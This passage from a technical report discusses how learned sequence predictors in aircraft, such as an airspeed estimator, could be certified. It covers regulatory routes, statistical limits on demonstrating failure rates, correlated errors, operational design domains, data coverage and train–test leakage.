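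The properties suit learned models in one respect, because none of them requires a readable design. A thousand recorded flights can support an argument about correctness just as a code review can. Innocuity is much harder to show. In ordinary software, a reviewer can point to a function that nobody asked for and show that it is switched off. In the airspeed estimator, the same weights produce both good and bad estimates, so there is no separate function to switch off, and the applicant would again have to argue about how the whole network behaves on untested inputs.

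### Which sequence predictors these routes admit

The table compares the routes as they stand in December 2026. Its static models include recurrent networks that carry their hidden state from one window to the next. "Eligible" means only that an applicant can use the route, and the applicant would still have to produce the evidence.

| Sequence predictor | EASA guidance and proposed rules | Draft ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | FAA |
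|---|---|---|---|
| Static, supervised, DAL D, such as an advisory display with minor failure effects | Eligible | In scope | Case by case, with Recommended Cruise Level as a precedent for the method |
| Static, supervised, DAL C, such as an advisory airspeed with major failure effects | Eligible | In scope | Case by case, above the level of the Collins precedent |
| Static, supervised, DAL A or B, such as an airspeed feeding the automatic flight controls | Excluded at first | Excluded | Case by case, but the FAA intends to start with less critical functions |
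| Static path predictor on an air traffic controller's screen | Eligible, with limits on criticality | In scope up to the ground equivalents of DAL C | Outside the Collins agreement, which covers airborne equipment |
| Unsupervised model, such as a detector of unusual engine vibration trained without labels | Discussed in NPA 2025-07, but outside EASA's initial limits | Excluded | Case by case |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning | Draft guidance only, since June 2026 | Excluded, with an analysis due in June 2027 | Case by case |
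| Any predictor that keeps learning in service | Excluded | Excluded | Outside the initial approvals, which cover static models |

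## Failure-rate targets and how much testing could show they are met

Regulators state their limits as probabilities, but a static model always gives the same answer to the same input window. The only randomness is in which windows an aircraft produces.

Pai defines a model's probability of failure on this basis:

Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation, y is the correct output, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model's output f(x) is wrong and 0 if it is right. The result is the share of inputs in service that the model gets wrong. For a numerical output, engineers must first decide what counts as wrong, such as an airspeed that is off by more than 10 knots.

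Under this definition, the failure probability depends on the flight conditions as well as on the model. Suppose the airspeed estimator is wrong in half of all windows recorded in severe icing and right in all others. On routes where one window in 10,000 has severe icing, its failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵. With the same weights, its failure probability is 5 × 10⁻³ on routes where one window in 100 has severe icing.

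### From the aircraft's target to a miss rate per image

Pai uses the example of the emergency braking system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. Pai starts from the limit for a minor failure condition, 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree from an earlier study divides this allowance among the possible causes and leaves 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs that the network fails to report. Pai halves that figure to account for an average of two signs on a four-hour flight, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

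The system does not rely on one image. It collects the network's answers for 12 successive images and confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection, so it fails when 7 or more are misses. If each image is missed with probability p, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives the chance of failure:

Pr(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, which Pai rounds down to a requirement of at most 0.1. By this formula, a network that misses one image in ten would fail to report about one sign in 20,000 (5 × 10⁻⁵), a quarter of the allowance.

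This very favourable result depends on the misses being independent, and Pai concedes that they are not, because the images come from one camera moving towards one sign. In the example, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to stop. If the camera can detect a sign from 85 metres, it has about 1.2 seconds to take all 12 images, so a sign half hidden by glare in the first image will probably still be half hidden in the last.

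Pai defends the binomial model as a way only to set the requirements, and says engineers must verify the finished system on realistic, correlated images. That is a sound rule for testing, but it weakens the claim that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction". If a network missed either every image of a sign or none, it could have a miss rate of exactly 0.1, meet the per-image requirement and still fail to report one sign in ten, 500 times the allowance. Engineers would have to test whole approaches to signs instead of relying on the per-image score. Pai also leaves out false detections and acknowledges that this makes the present requirements too optimistic.

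### How many failure-free hours a target needs

If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour and failures are independent, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A tester who has seen no failures in T hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/T. The 95% means that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, not that there is a 95% probability that this system's rate is at most 3/T.

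| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year | 1,000 such aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 1 year | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 100 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10,000 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1 million years | 1,000 years |

A table in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, gives the same 3 billion hours for a rate of 10⁻⁹, and 4.6 billion for 99% confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) puts the world's commercial traffic at roughly 40 million flights a year. If flights averaged two and a half hours, the world's commercial traffic would take 30 years to reach 3 billion hours.

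These are minimum figures. A single failure during testing raises the requirement from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ hours. The hours also count for only one version of the model, so retraining restarts the count.

Testing could show that some predictors meet the targets in the two upper rows. Engineers can replay recorded flights through the airspeed estimator on the ground, much faster than real time, and an airline with 100 aircraft records 300,000 hours in a year. The draft European and joint standards cover components only up to DAL C, whose matching limit is 10⁻⁵, so testing might be enough to show that those components meet their targets. Replay doesn't work for a controller, since its commands would have changed the rest of the flight.

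Even for the estimator, the hours have to come from the conditions in which the crew will rely on it. If only 1% of recorded hours had icing severe enough to threaten the probes, 300,000 hours would include 3,000 relevant ones, which would support a failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour in icing, however well the estimator did in clear air.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

The classic argument that testing cannot confirm the strictest targets is Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They start by accepting that software has a kind of failure rate. A program is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs arrive at random, so its errors do too. If each input causes a failure with probability p and the program processes K inputs an hour, the probability of failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−Kpt). At ten inputs a second,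 keeping that probability below 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight requires p to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

At a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a tester running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years.

Faster testing helps only when a system handles few inputs. A predictor that estimates a bearing's remaining life once a day has far fewer chances to fail than a flight control program, and Butler and Finelli calculate that testing such a slow system would take only 1.3 years at a tenth of a second per test. That testing would still require more than 400 million cases with known right answers, and no airline has that many bearing histories.

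Engineers could also save time by extrapolating from the way programs usually improve as they find and fix bugs. A reliability growth model fits a curve to that improvement to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as engineers fixed six bugs. On the fitted curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

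Extrapolation is even less suitable for a learned model. An engineer fixing ordinary software may change a few lines, but retraining the airspeed estimator on a window it got wrong can alter all 17,000 weights, including those that produced good estimates on other windows.

The remaining option is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails once in a million executions independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 10⁻² per hour. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would allow. Testers also could not confirm independence at the level required, because a joint failure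 rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would probably produce no joint failures in 100 years of testing.

The argument is strong for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the range to which Butler and Finelli apply it. They call the range from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ "moderate reliability", so the argument is no reason to excuse a DAL C predictor from measurement.

### What evidence other than testing adds

Testers usually know more about a system than its test results. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how far other evidence could close the gap between what testing can show and the failure-rate target. They started from the premise that engineers who quantify the rest of an aircraft's risk should quantify the risk from software too. They defended the 10⁻⁹ target as reasonable because it means about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of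 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

A Bayesian assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it as test results arrive. For an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting another 10⁹ hours would require 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the system has an even chance of lasting a million more, an assessor must essentially have believed that before testing began.

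A strong claim therefore needs a strong prior, and Littlewood and Strigini consider where one could come from. The obvious source is a good development process. If an assessor who initially knew nothing about a process sees it produce n successful systems in n attempts, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even this assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity. They find similar gaps in the other sources. Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a mathematical proof applies to a formal description that may not match the world. Combining all the evidence helps, but not enough to make up the several orders of magnitude that are missing.

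The limit in their conclusion depends on the system and on the evidence available about it, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011) in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They reject the reading, sometimes quoted, that it is a fixed ceiling for software, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible since 1993, so the doubt is now whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test software recognises a wrong answer.

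Later work has made the use of prior evidence more rigorous. An assessor can seldom justify a complete prior, but may be able to defend one statement about it. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only that much and then calculates the least favourable result consistent with it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act) and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The least favourable belief puts the 75% at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the other 25% just above 10⁻⁴, where a bad system is hardest to expose. After n successful, independent tests, the confidence is

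c = 0.75 · (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75 · (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25 · (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

With this prior, the assessor reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests, compared with 30,000 under the zero-failure rule, although the 95% here is a degree of belief about the system and the rule's 95% is not. The prior evidence reduces the testing by about a third, which is useful at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. If the same prior were rescaled to a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the assessor would still need 2 billion hours.

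Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to the probability that software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. They warn that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. An applicant who has used the least favourable prior for "the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵" cannot reuse it for "the next 1,000 flights will be failure-free" and assume the answer is still conservative.

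### Errors that persist from one reading to the next

All these calculations assume that tests are independent, and a sequence predictor provides very few independent tests. The airspeed estimator's successive windows share 99 of their 100 rows, so if it reads 4 knots high now, it will almost certainly read about 4 knots high a tenth of a second later.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between successive errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. If the correlation fades steadily with distance, so that errors k readings apart have correlation ρᵏ, then n readings carry about as much information on the mean error as this many independent ones:

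n_eff = n · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

An hour at ten readings a second gives 36,000 readings. With ρ = 0.99, they are equivalent to about 181 independent ones, or one every 20 seconds. If individual errors typically vary by 3 knots, a tester who treated all the readings as independent would report an uncertainty of about 0.016 knots in the hour's mean error, when the real uncertainty is about 0.22 knots. Even 181 may be too high, because an error caused by the aircraft's weight or a badly calibrated sensor can last the whole flight, making the hour closer to a single observation.

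Persistence has a larger effect on rare failures. If a network misses each of 12 images with probability 0.1, the chance that it misses all 12 is 10⁻¹² if the misses are independent and 0.1 if they fully coincide. These probabilities differ by a factor of 100 billion, but the per-image score is the same in both cases because it does not measure whether misses coincide.

For longer sequences, Salako and Zhao use a simple model with two parameters: x, the overall probability of failure, and λ, here the probability that one failure is followed by another. The correlation between successive results is (λ − x)/(1 − x). The estimator discussed earlier misses its 10-knot limit in one window in a million, or once every 28 hours on average. If its misses were independent, each would last a tenth of a second. With λ = 0.99, misses come in runs about 2,800 hours apart, and each run gives the crew a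 wrong airspeed for an average of 100 readings, or ten seconds. These runs are rarer than isolated misses but probably more dangerous, so assessors have to specify how long an error must last to count as a failure.

Testers can seriously overstate reliability if they treat each reading as an independent test. In 300 failure-free hours, the estimator produces 10.8 million readings, and the zero-failure rule would give an upper limit of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ on the fraction that fail. If failures come in runs of 100, the correct limit is 100 times higher. Counting hours or flights avoids this error, though two flights through the same storm are not independent either.

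There are physical reasons to expect failures to come in runs. Salako and Zhao describe a system's inputs as a path that can enter a region where the system fails and stay there for a while, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather. They also mention programs whose internal state becomes corrupted, so that later steps fail too. A recurrent network that carries its hidden state from window to window could also keep failing after one bad reading.

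Nobody can know λ exactly before testing, and even slight doubt about it matters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered an assessor who gives a 5% chance to successive results being positively correlated and another 5% to their being negatively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because a long run of successes may mean either that the system is very good or that the results are so strongly correlated that a poor system keeps passing after an initial success. With perfect correlation, a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would pass any number of tests with a probability of about 0.9999. Without such correlation, a good but imperfect system would eventually fail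 a test, so a very long run of successes starts to favour strong correlation as the explanation.

The worst case is extreme, since storms end and aircraft land. An applicant who can show that errors do not carry over from one flight to the next has good reason to reject it. A few isolated failures can also help, because they are evidence that failures do not come in long runs. Salako and Zhao find that isolated failures sometimes give an assessor more confidence than a perfect record would.

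Confidence also does not collapse if the software may contain no faults. An assessor who is 70% sure the software is fault-free, with a 5% doubt about positive correlation, would see confidence level off at about 93%. This argument suits a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but it is little use for a neural network, because hardly anyone would claim that the airspeed estimator is within 10 knots for every window it could receive.

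### Whether software should have a failure probability at all

DO-178C warns developers not to treat a software level as a failure rate, and it offers no guidance on predicting reliability because the available methods were not trusted. Daniels and Tudor defend that position, objecting most to the assumption that software has the same chance of success every time it runs. A program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs will pass 65,535 tests and fail the next one. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run correctly for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each would reveal neither fault.

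They propose to rely on good requirements, careful development and mathematical proof. As evidence, they point to nearly 30 years in which software developed to DO-178B or its successor never caused the loss of an airliner in passenger service by failing to implement its requirements. The accidents in which software played a part, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, resulted from unsafe requirements.

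Littlewood and Strigini had already answered critics of this kind in their 2011 article. They argued that nobody can be certain a system is good enough, and that probability is the usual way to express uncertainty. If two engineers disagree about which development practices are safer, they disagree about which would lead to fewer accidents, and that is a question about frequencies. If the calculation shows little reason for confidence before a system enters service, Littlewood and Strigini consider that a benefit of the method.

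Daniels and Tudor's service record is also a statistical argument. If the software concerned had flown a billion hours without causing such a loss, the zero-failure rule would put the rate at no more than 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But that record took decades of passenger flights to build up, and it covers conventional software.

Daniels and Tudor's objection about counters and stored data does not apply to a static convolutional network, which keeps nothing from one window to the next. They accept that a constant failure probability may be reasonable for simple software without memory. Their objection about changing environments still applies in full, because the network's failure probability depends on the inputs it receives.

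Their alternative is also much harder to apply to a learned model, because it depends on aiming for correct software, while developers of learned models expect some wrong outputs and routinely report an error rate. Pai therefore enters the network's poor performance in the fault tree as an event with a probability, a treatment that conventional practice reserves for hardware. Leaving it out would amount to assigning zero probability to errors the developers have already measured.

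## The operating conditions a predictor is approved for and what its test data prove

A failure probability holds only for the mix of inputs it was estimated from, so an applicant has to state which inputs the predictor is for. This statement, called the operational design domain (ODD), sets out the conditions and input values that the approval applies to. EASA expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably within the ODD its developer declares. The applicant therefore has to show that the test data cover the ODD and that good performance on them will carry over to future flights.

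### The ODD and the sets it resembles

Three other things are easy to mistake for the ODD. The aircraft's operating envelope is the range of altitudes and speeds at which it may fly. The training distribution describes which inputs occur in the training data and how often. The inputs in service are all those the aircraft feeds to the component, including any that nobody planned for.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses a component that works only during takeoff to show how these sets differ. The envelope covers every phase of flight, but the component needs only the lowest and slowest part of it. Its ODD therefore runs from a standstill to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. The engineers have too few recordings of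 takeoffs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model itself to altitudes at or above sea level, and the rest of the component has to handle anything lower. Cargo aircraft with high takeoff weights are later found to exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the designers meant to exclude such aircraft, or they missed a requirement and discovered it only once the component was in service.

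A simple range check would catch the cargo aircraft but not two other kinds of bad input that Kaakai and colleagues describe. An "inlier" is a wrong value that lands inside the ODD, such as an altitude of 2,000 feet that was 20,000 before a data-handling error. "Novelty" data are correct values that should be outside the ODD but satisfy every listed limit because the designers left out a parameter that matters. Sequence predictors are especially prone to novelty.

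### Why a list of ranges does not describe a window

An ODD that gives a range for each quantity describes a single moment, but the airspeed estimator takes in a window of a hundred moments. Suppose two windows end at 15,000 feet and 220 knots. The first comes from an ordinary climb with steady pitch and thrust. The second comes from the end of a stall recovery. The wing had met the air at too steep an angle and lost lift, so the pilot lowered the nose, and the aircraft gained 50 knots in ten seconds before levelling out.

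Every row of both windows lies between 120 and 350 knots, so a range check accepts both. But in the second window the airflow was disturbed, and the elevator did not have its usual effect on the aircraft's rotation. A network that learned from ordinary flights how elevator, thrust and speed are related could be badly wrong in that window. In Kaakai and colleagues' terms, the stall recovery is novelty data, and the missing parameter is the aircraft's recent history. The designers can't comfortably exclude stalls, because crews misled by blocked probes have stalled aircraft.

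An ODD for a sequence predictor therefore needs conditions that apply to whole windows. For the airspeed estimator, these might be that airspeed is between 120 and 350 knots in every row, not only the last, that no more than one row is missing, and that the stall warning has been silent for the past minute. The ODD might also limit how fast thrust and pitch may change. If the network carries its hidden state from one window to the next, the ODD has to cover everything since the software last cleared that state, not only the latest ten seconds.

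### A published method for writing an ODD

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method developed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). EASA requires an operational design domain (ODD) but does not prescribe how to write one. It uses "ODD" for the learned component and "operational domain" for the whole system. Carmakers use "ODD" for the whole vehicle, which causes some confusion.

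The method has five steps. First, developers describe how people will use the system, including what happens when it leaves its intended conditions. Second, they write down the operational domain of the whole system. Third, they break the system into functions and decide which of those a learned component will perform. Fourth, they derive that component's ODD from the system's operational domain by dropping conditions that do not concern the component and converting the others into quantities it can detect. Finally, they choose the model's inputs and architecture.

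Werner and colleagues tried the method on PyCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. One of its components advises the pilot to climb or descend. The system's operational domain gives each aircraft's altitude, but this component only needs the difference between them. Two aircraft that each climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute can close a gap of 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds the component looks ahead, so the ODD includes differences of up to 10,000 feet either way. Some of the entries in the finished ODD are:

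| Attribute | Permitted value | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute | Blank |
| Altitude relative to own aircraft | −10,000 to 10,000 feet | Blank |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | 0 to 60 seconds | Blank |
| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds | Constant |
| GPS error | None | Constant |

The full table also has columns for the unit, the sensor that supplies each value, and whether the ODD includes or excludes the condition. Developers assume that anything they leave out has no effect on the component, and must then check that assumption. An earlier ODD for a similar system listed 6 attributes, while the DLR method produced 16 for the component that advises turns. The earlier ODD did not mention the type of aircraft, so a data set containing helicopters would have complied with it.

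The distribution column matters because a test score predicts performance in service only if the inputs there come from the same distribution as the test data. Werner and colleagues could fill it in only for constants, because the other distributions depend on data that nobody had yet collected. The constants are also doubtful. For example, the table assumes that pilots react in zero seconds, which is impossible, though a reviewer can at least see the assumption and object to it.

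Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table cannot express anything about time, which is a more serious gap for sequence predictors. It also cannot make one parameter's limits depend on another's. For the airspeed estimator, the table could list a flap range from fully up to fully down and an airspeed range from 120 to 350 knots. It would then include full flaps at 350 knots, a combination that could damage the aircraft and that no test flight will cover. Engineers would have to add limits that link parameters separately, along with all conditions on whole windows.

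### Do the data fill the ODD?

Regulators ask for data that are both complete and representative. EASA (2024) defines both terms in slides on MLEAP, a research project it commissioned on approving machine learning. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they will be in actual use.

These aims conflict. If one flight in 100 meets severe icing, a representative set of 10,000 flights has only 100 with severe icing, which may be too few to cover the different kinds. Engineers could add such flights until they make up half the set, but the overall score would then be misleading. Suppose the estimator exceeds its 10-knot limit on 0.1% of clear flights and 5% of icy ones. It would exceed the limit on about 0.15% of flights in service but 2.55% of flights in the icing-heavy set. Engineers can solve this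 by reporting a score for each condition and weighting the scores by how common each condition is, but they need to know those frequencies.

EASA's guidance on objective DM-08 calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" but does not specify how much is enough. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring completeness by dividing the ODD into small boxes and requiring at least one test case in every box that matters.

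Engineers first merge parameters that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and intensity of rain. They work out which parameters depend on each other, and use those relationships to rule out combinations that are impossible or harmless. They then cut each remaining parameter into bins, with sizes that depend on how critical it is to safety. Coverage is the share of the remaining combinations that contain at least one test case:

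coverage = (combinations with a test case) / (combinations that remain)

The result has to be 1. If it isn't, the method lists the empty combinations so that engineers can run those cases and check again.

Stefani and colleagues applied this to VerticalCAS, another collision-avoidance system. They divided the altitude difference into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60. This gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60, or about 6.1 million, combinations before counting the system's previous advice. Their database had 1.97 million rows, so it could cover less than a third of those combinations even if every row fell in a different one. Physical constraints ruled out many combinations. For example, aircraft that are far apart in altitude cannot collide when only a few seconds remain, so those combinations need no test. The method cut the space to be verified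 by roughly 60%.

Removing a combination because it is impossible is much safer than removing it because it is rare. Stefani and colleagues allow removal for rarity only if the regulator agrees, and they keep any combination whose relevance is uncertain. They also note that full coverage does not guarantee correct behaviour. One test in a box 30 feet high and one second long shows how the system behaves at only one point in it.

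The method would be harder to apply to the airspeed estimator, because a single row of its input already allows 10¹² combinations. Engineers could instead describe each window by a few summaries, such as its lowest speed, its largest change in thrust and its steepest bank. Six summaries, each divided into ten bands, give a million combinations, and a large airline's recordings might cover most of them. But if the summaries were badly chosen, a climb and a stall recovery could fall into the same combination. Stefani and colleagues warn of a similar risk in merging parameters, and suggest temporarily splitting a merged group to see whether any dangerous behaviour appears.

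### What the MLEAP project found

The MLEAP project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. Its members were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They collected more than 80 methods for judging data, selected about 20 and tried them on simple public data sets. They then tried the most promising on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones.

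| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Compresses many variables into a few, so that gaps show up on a plot | The collision data, which are complete by construction, showed regular patterns and a strong imbalance |
| Search for uncovered patterns | Looks for combinations of values with too few examples | Useful for completeness when there are few variables, but dependent on the threshold for "too few" |
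| Entropy | Compares how varied the images in each class are | A coarse first check, since a high value may only mean that a class is harder |
| Similarity between samples | Turns recordings into lists of numbers and compares them | None of four speech encodings captured meaning |
| Neuron coverage | Records which parts of the network respond to the data | Extra altered photographs made no difference to the trends |
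| Cleanlab, an open-source tool | Flags likely labelling errors, outliers and near-duplicates | Useful for classification, but dependent on a good model and on people to examine what it flags |

Even a clear plot can be hard to interpret. When the team added altered copies of photographs to the damage data, the points became denser but covered a smaller area. The slides describe this as a gain in completeness and a loss in representativeness. Under the project's definitions, the smaller area could equally mean a loss in completeness.

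The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* identifies more than 15 factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of a data set, and concludes that no tested method isolated even a subset of them. Experts had to analyze every result carefully, and each combination of task and data needed its own mix of methods. The basic difficulty, according to the report, is that nobody can objectively measure how much of something a data set covers without already knowing that thing's full extent.

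There is even less evidence for flight-sensor predictors. The project's listed data sets included only one time series besides speech, a public collection of heartbeat recordings. Nobody in the project tested these methods on windows of data from an aircraft's instruments.

### Leakage between training and test data

Even a complete and representative test set can give a false score if it contains information the model saw in training. This is called leakage, and overlapping windows make it very easy to cause.

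Suppose engineers cut recorded flights into 100-row windows that start one row, or a tenth of a second, apart, then shuffle them and put 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. Each test window shares 99 rows with the window before it and 99 with the window after it. There is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of those two neighbours is in the training set. If the airspeed changes by no more than 2 knots a second, that neighbour's true airspeed is within 0.2 knots of the test window's.

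A program could therefore get within 0.2 knots nearly every time on this test by finding the most similar training window and copying its answer, without having learned anything about how aircraft fly. On a new flight, the most similar window might come from an aircraft 20 tonnes lighter, and the copied airspeed could be wrong by 20 knots. A large network can behave partly like such a program, and doing so would raise its score on the shuffled test.

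Engine data leak in a slightly different way, because every window from one engine's life leads up to the same failure. If some of those windows are in the training set and the rest are in the test set, a network can learn to identify the engine, perhaps by a slightly high exhaust temperature, and link it to its failure time. It will then score well on the test windows, but it can't do the same for an engine that is still flying, because that engine's failure is not in the training data.

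The remedy is to divide the data before cutting it into windows, and to keep everything from one source on one side. Which source to use depends on what will be new in service:

- Splitting by flight tests how the predictor does on new flights by aircraft it has already seen.
- Splitting by aircraft or engine tests it on new machines, each with its own sensor errors and wear.
- Splitting by operator tests it on an airline with different routes, procedures and maintenance.

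An avionics manufacturer that plans to sell the airspeed estimator to new airlines needs the third kind of split. The drawback is a very small sample of airlines, because 10,000 flights may come from only 50 aircraft and 5 airlines.

MLEAP's work on speech shows how much the source of the data can matter. An Airbus model trained on recordings from a few French airports did excellently on Airbus's own data and poorly on public recordings from other European airports. The slides suggest overfitting as a possible cause, and mention the narrow source of the data, the audio quality and the type of model. The comparison does not separate leakage from a real difference between airports. But a test set drawn only from Airbus's recordings could not have revealed the weakness, however carefully the engineers split the recordings.

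Leakage can also happen before the split. If engineers smooth a whole recording by averaging each reading with those on both sides, the last rows of a window contain traces of later readings, which would not exist yet in flight. Scaling the inputs with averages from the whole data set also passes information from the test flights into training, though usually less. Near-duplicates can cause leakage too. Cleanlab flagged 143 of them among the 3,659 photographs of dents in MLEAP's training set, and a pair on opposite sides of a split has the same effect as two overlapping windows.

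### How much a clean test score proves

Suppose the split is clean, and engineers run the finished estimator on 10,000 independent test flights. They count a flight as a failure if the estimate strays more than 10 knots from the true airspeed at any point. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the failure frequency in the test, p̂, is likely to be from the true frequency p:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

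Here n is the number of flights and ε is the margin of error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 flights, ε is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the estimator failed on 200 of those flights, its true failure frequency is probably between 0.6% and 3.4%.

The result is useful because it holds regardless of the network's size or how engineers trained it. But it is coarse at low failure rates, because the inequality allows for the worst possible variation in the results. If there were no failures in the 10,000 flights, the zero-failure rule would put the true frequency at no more than 0.03%, a much tighter bound than the inequality gives. Small test sets prove almost nothing. MLEAP's test set for lightning damage had three photographs, and the margin for three independent cases is 78 percentage points.

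The inequality also holds only if engineers chose the model before they looked at the test results. If they try 100 candidates on the same test flights and pick the best, the bound has to hold for all 100 at once. That replaces ln 40 with ln 4,000 and widens the margin to 2.0 points, so engineers should not use the test set until they have chosen a model.

### Why bounds for large networks are often useless

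In objective LM-14, EASA asks applicants to check, on test data, the generalisation bound that LM-04 requires. If engineers could calculate a bound from the training data, it could help them choose a type of network early on, and they could keep fewer flights back for testing.

The difficulty is that training amounts to choosing among an enormous number of candidates. The airspeed estimator has about 17,000 weights, and if each can take 256 values, there are 256^17,000 possible networks. To apply Hoeffding's inequality to the training flights, engineers would need a bound that holds for all of them at once, just as it had to for the 100 candidates:

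ε = √((17,000 · ln 256 + ln 40) / 2n)

With 10,000 independent training flights, ε is about 2.17, so the true failure frequency is guaranteed only to be within 217 percentage points of the frequency in training. Statisticians call such a bound vacuous, because every frequency between 0 and 100% satisfies it. Even for this small network, engineers would need about 19 million independent flights, roughly half a year of the world's commercial traffic, to reduce the margin to 5 points.

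Better bounds use a measure of the trained network's complexity, such as the size of its weights, instead of counting every possible network. MLEAP tested 17 bounds from several branches of theory. For small networks with a lot of data, some were tight. For deep networks, bounds calculated before training were vacuous, and those calculated afterwards were tighter but still too loose for useful assurance. The consortium also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that looks better by such a measure may do worse on new data.

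For the airspeed estimator, the held-out test flights are probably the strongest evidence of generalisation. An applicant could report a generalisation bound to satisfy LM-04, but a reviewer should check whether it is small enough to rule out an unacceptable failure rate.

Both kinds of bound hold only if n counts independent cases. The estimator produces 10,000 windows in less than 17 minutes, but 17 minutes of flying is too little to establish a failure frequency to within 1.4 percentage points. Counting flights instead of windows may not be enough either. If the error comes from how each aircraft's sensors are mounted, n is closer to the number of aircraft, and 50 aircraft give a margin of 19 percentage points.

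Statisticians have bounds for dependent data, which typically divide a long record into widely spaced blocks and treat the blocks as nearly independent. To use them, engineers have to know how quickly the dependence fades, which they can usually estimate only from the same data. Even then, the bound applies only to future flights that resemble the test flights, so a new sensor supplier or route network can invalidate it.

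### Prediction intervals

All these methods give one figure for the whole model. Conformal prediction instead calculates a range around each estimate, with very few assumptions. The MLEAP consortium lists it among the analyses that should supplement generalisation bounds.

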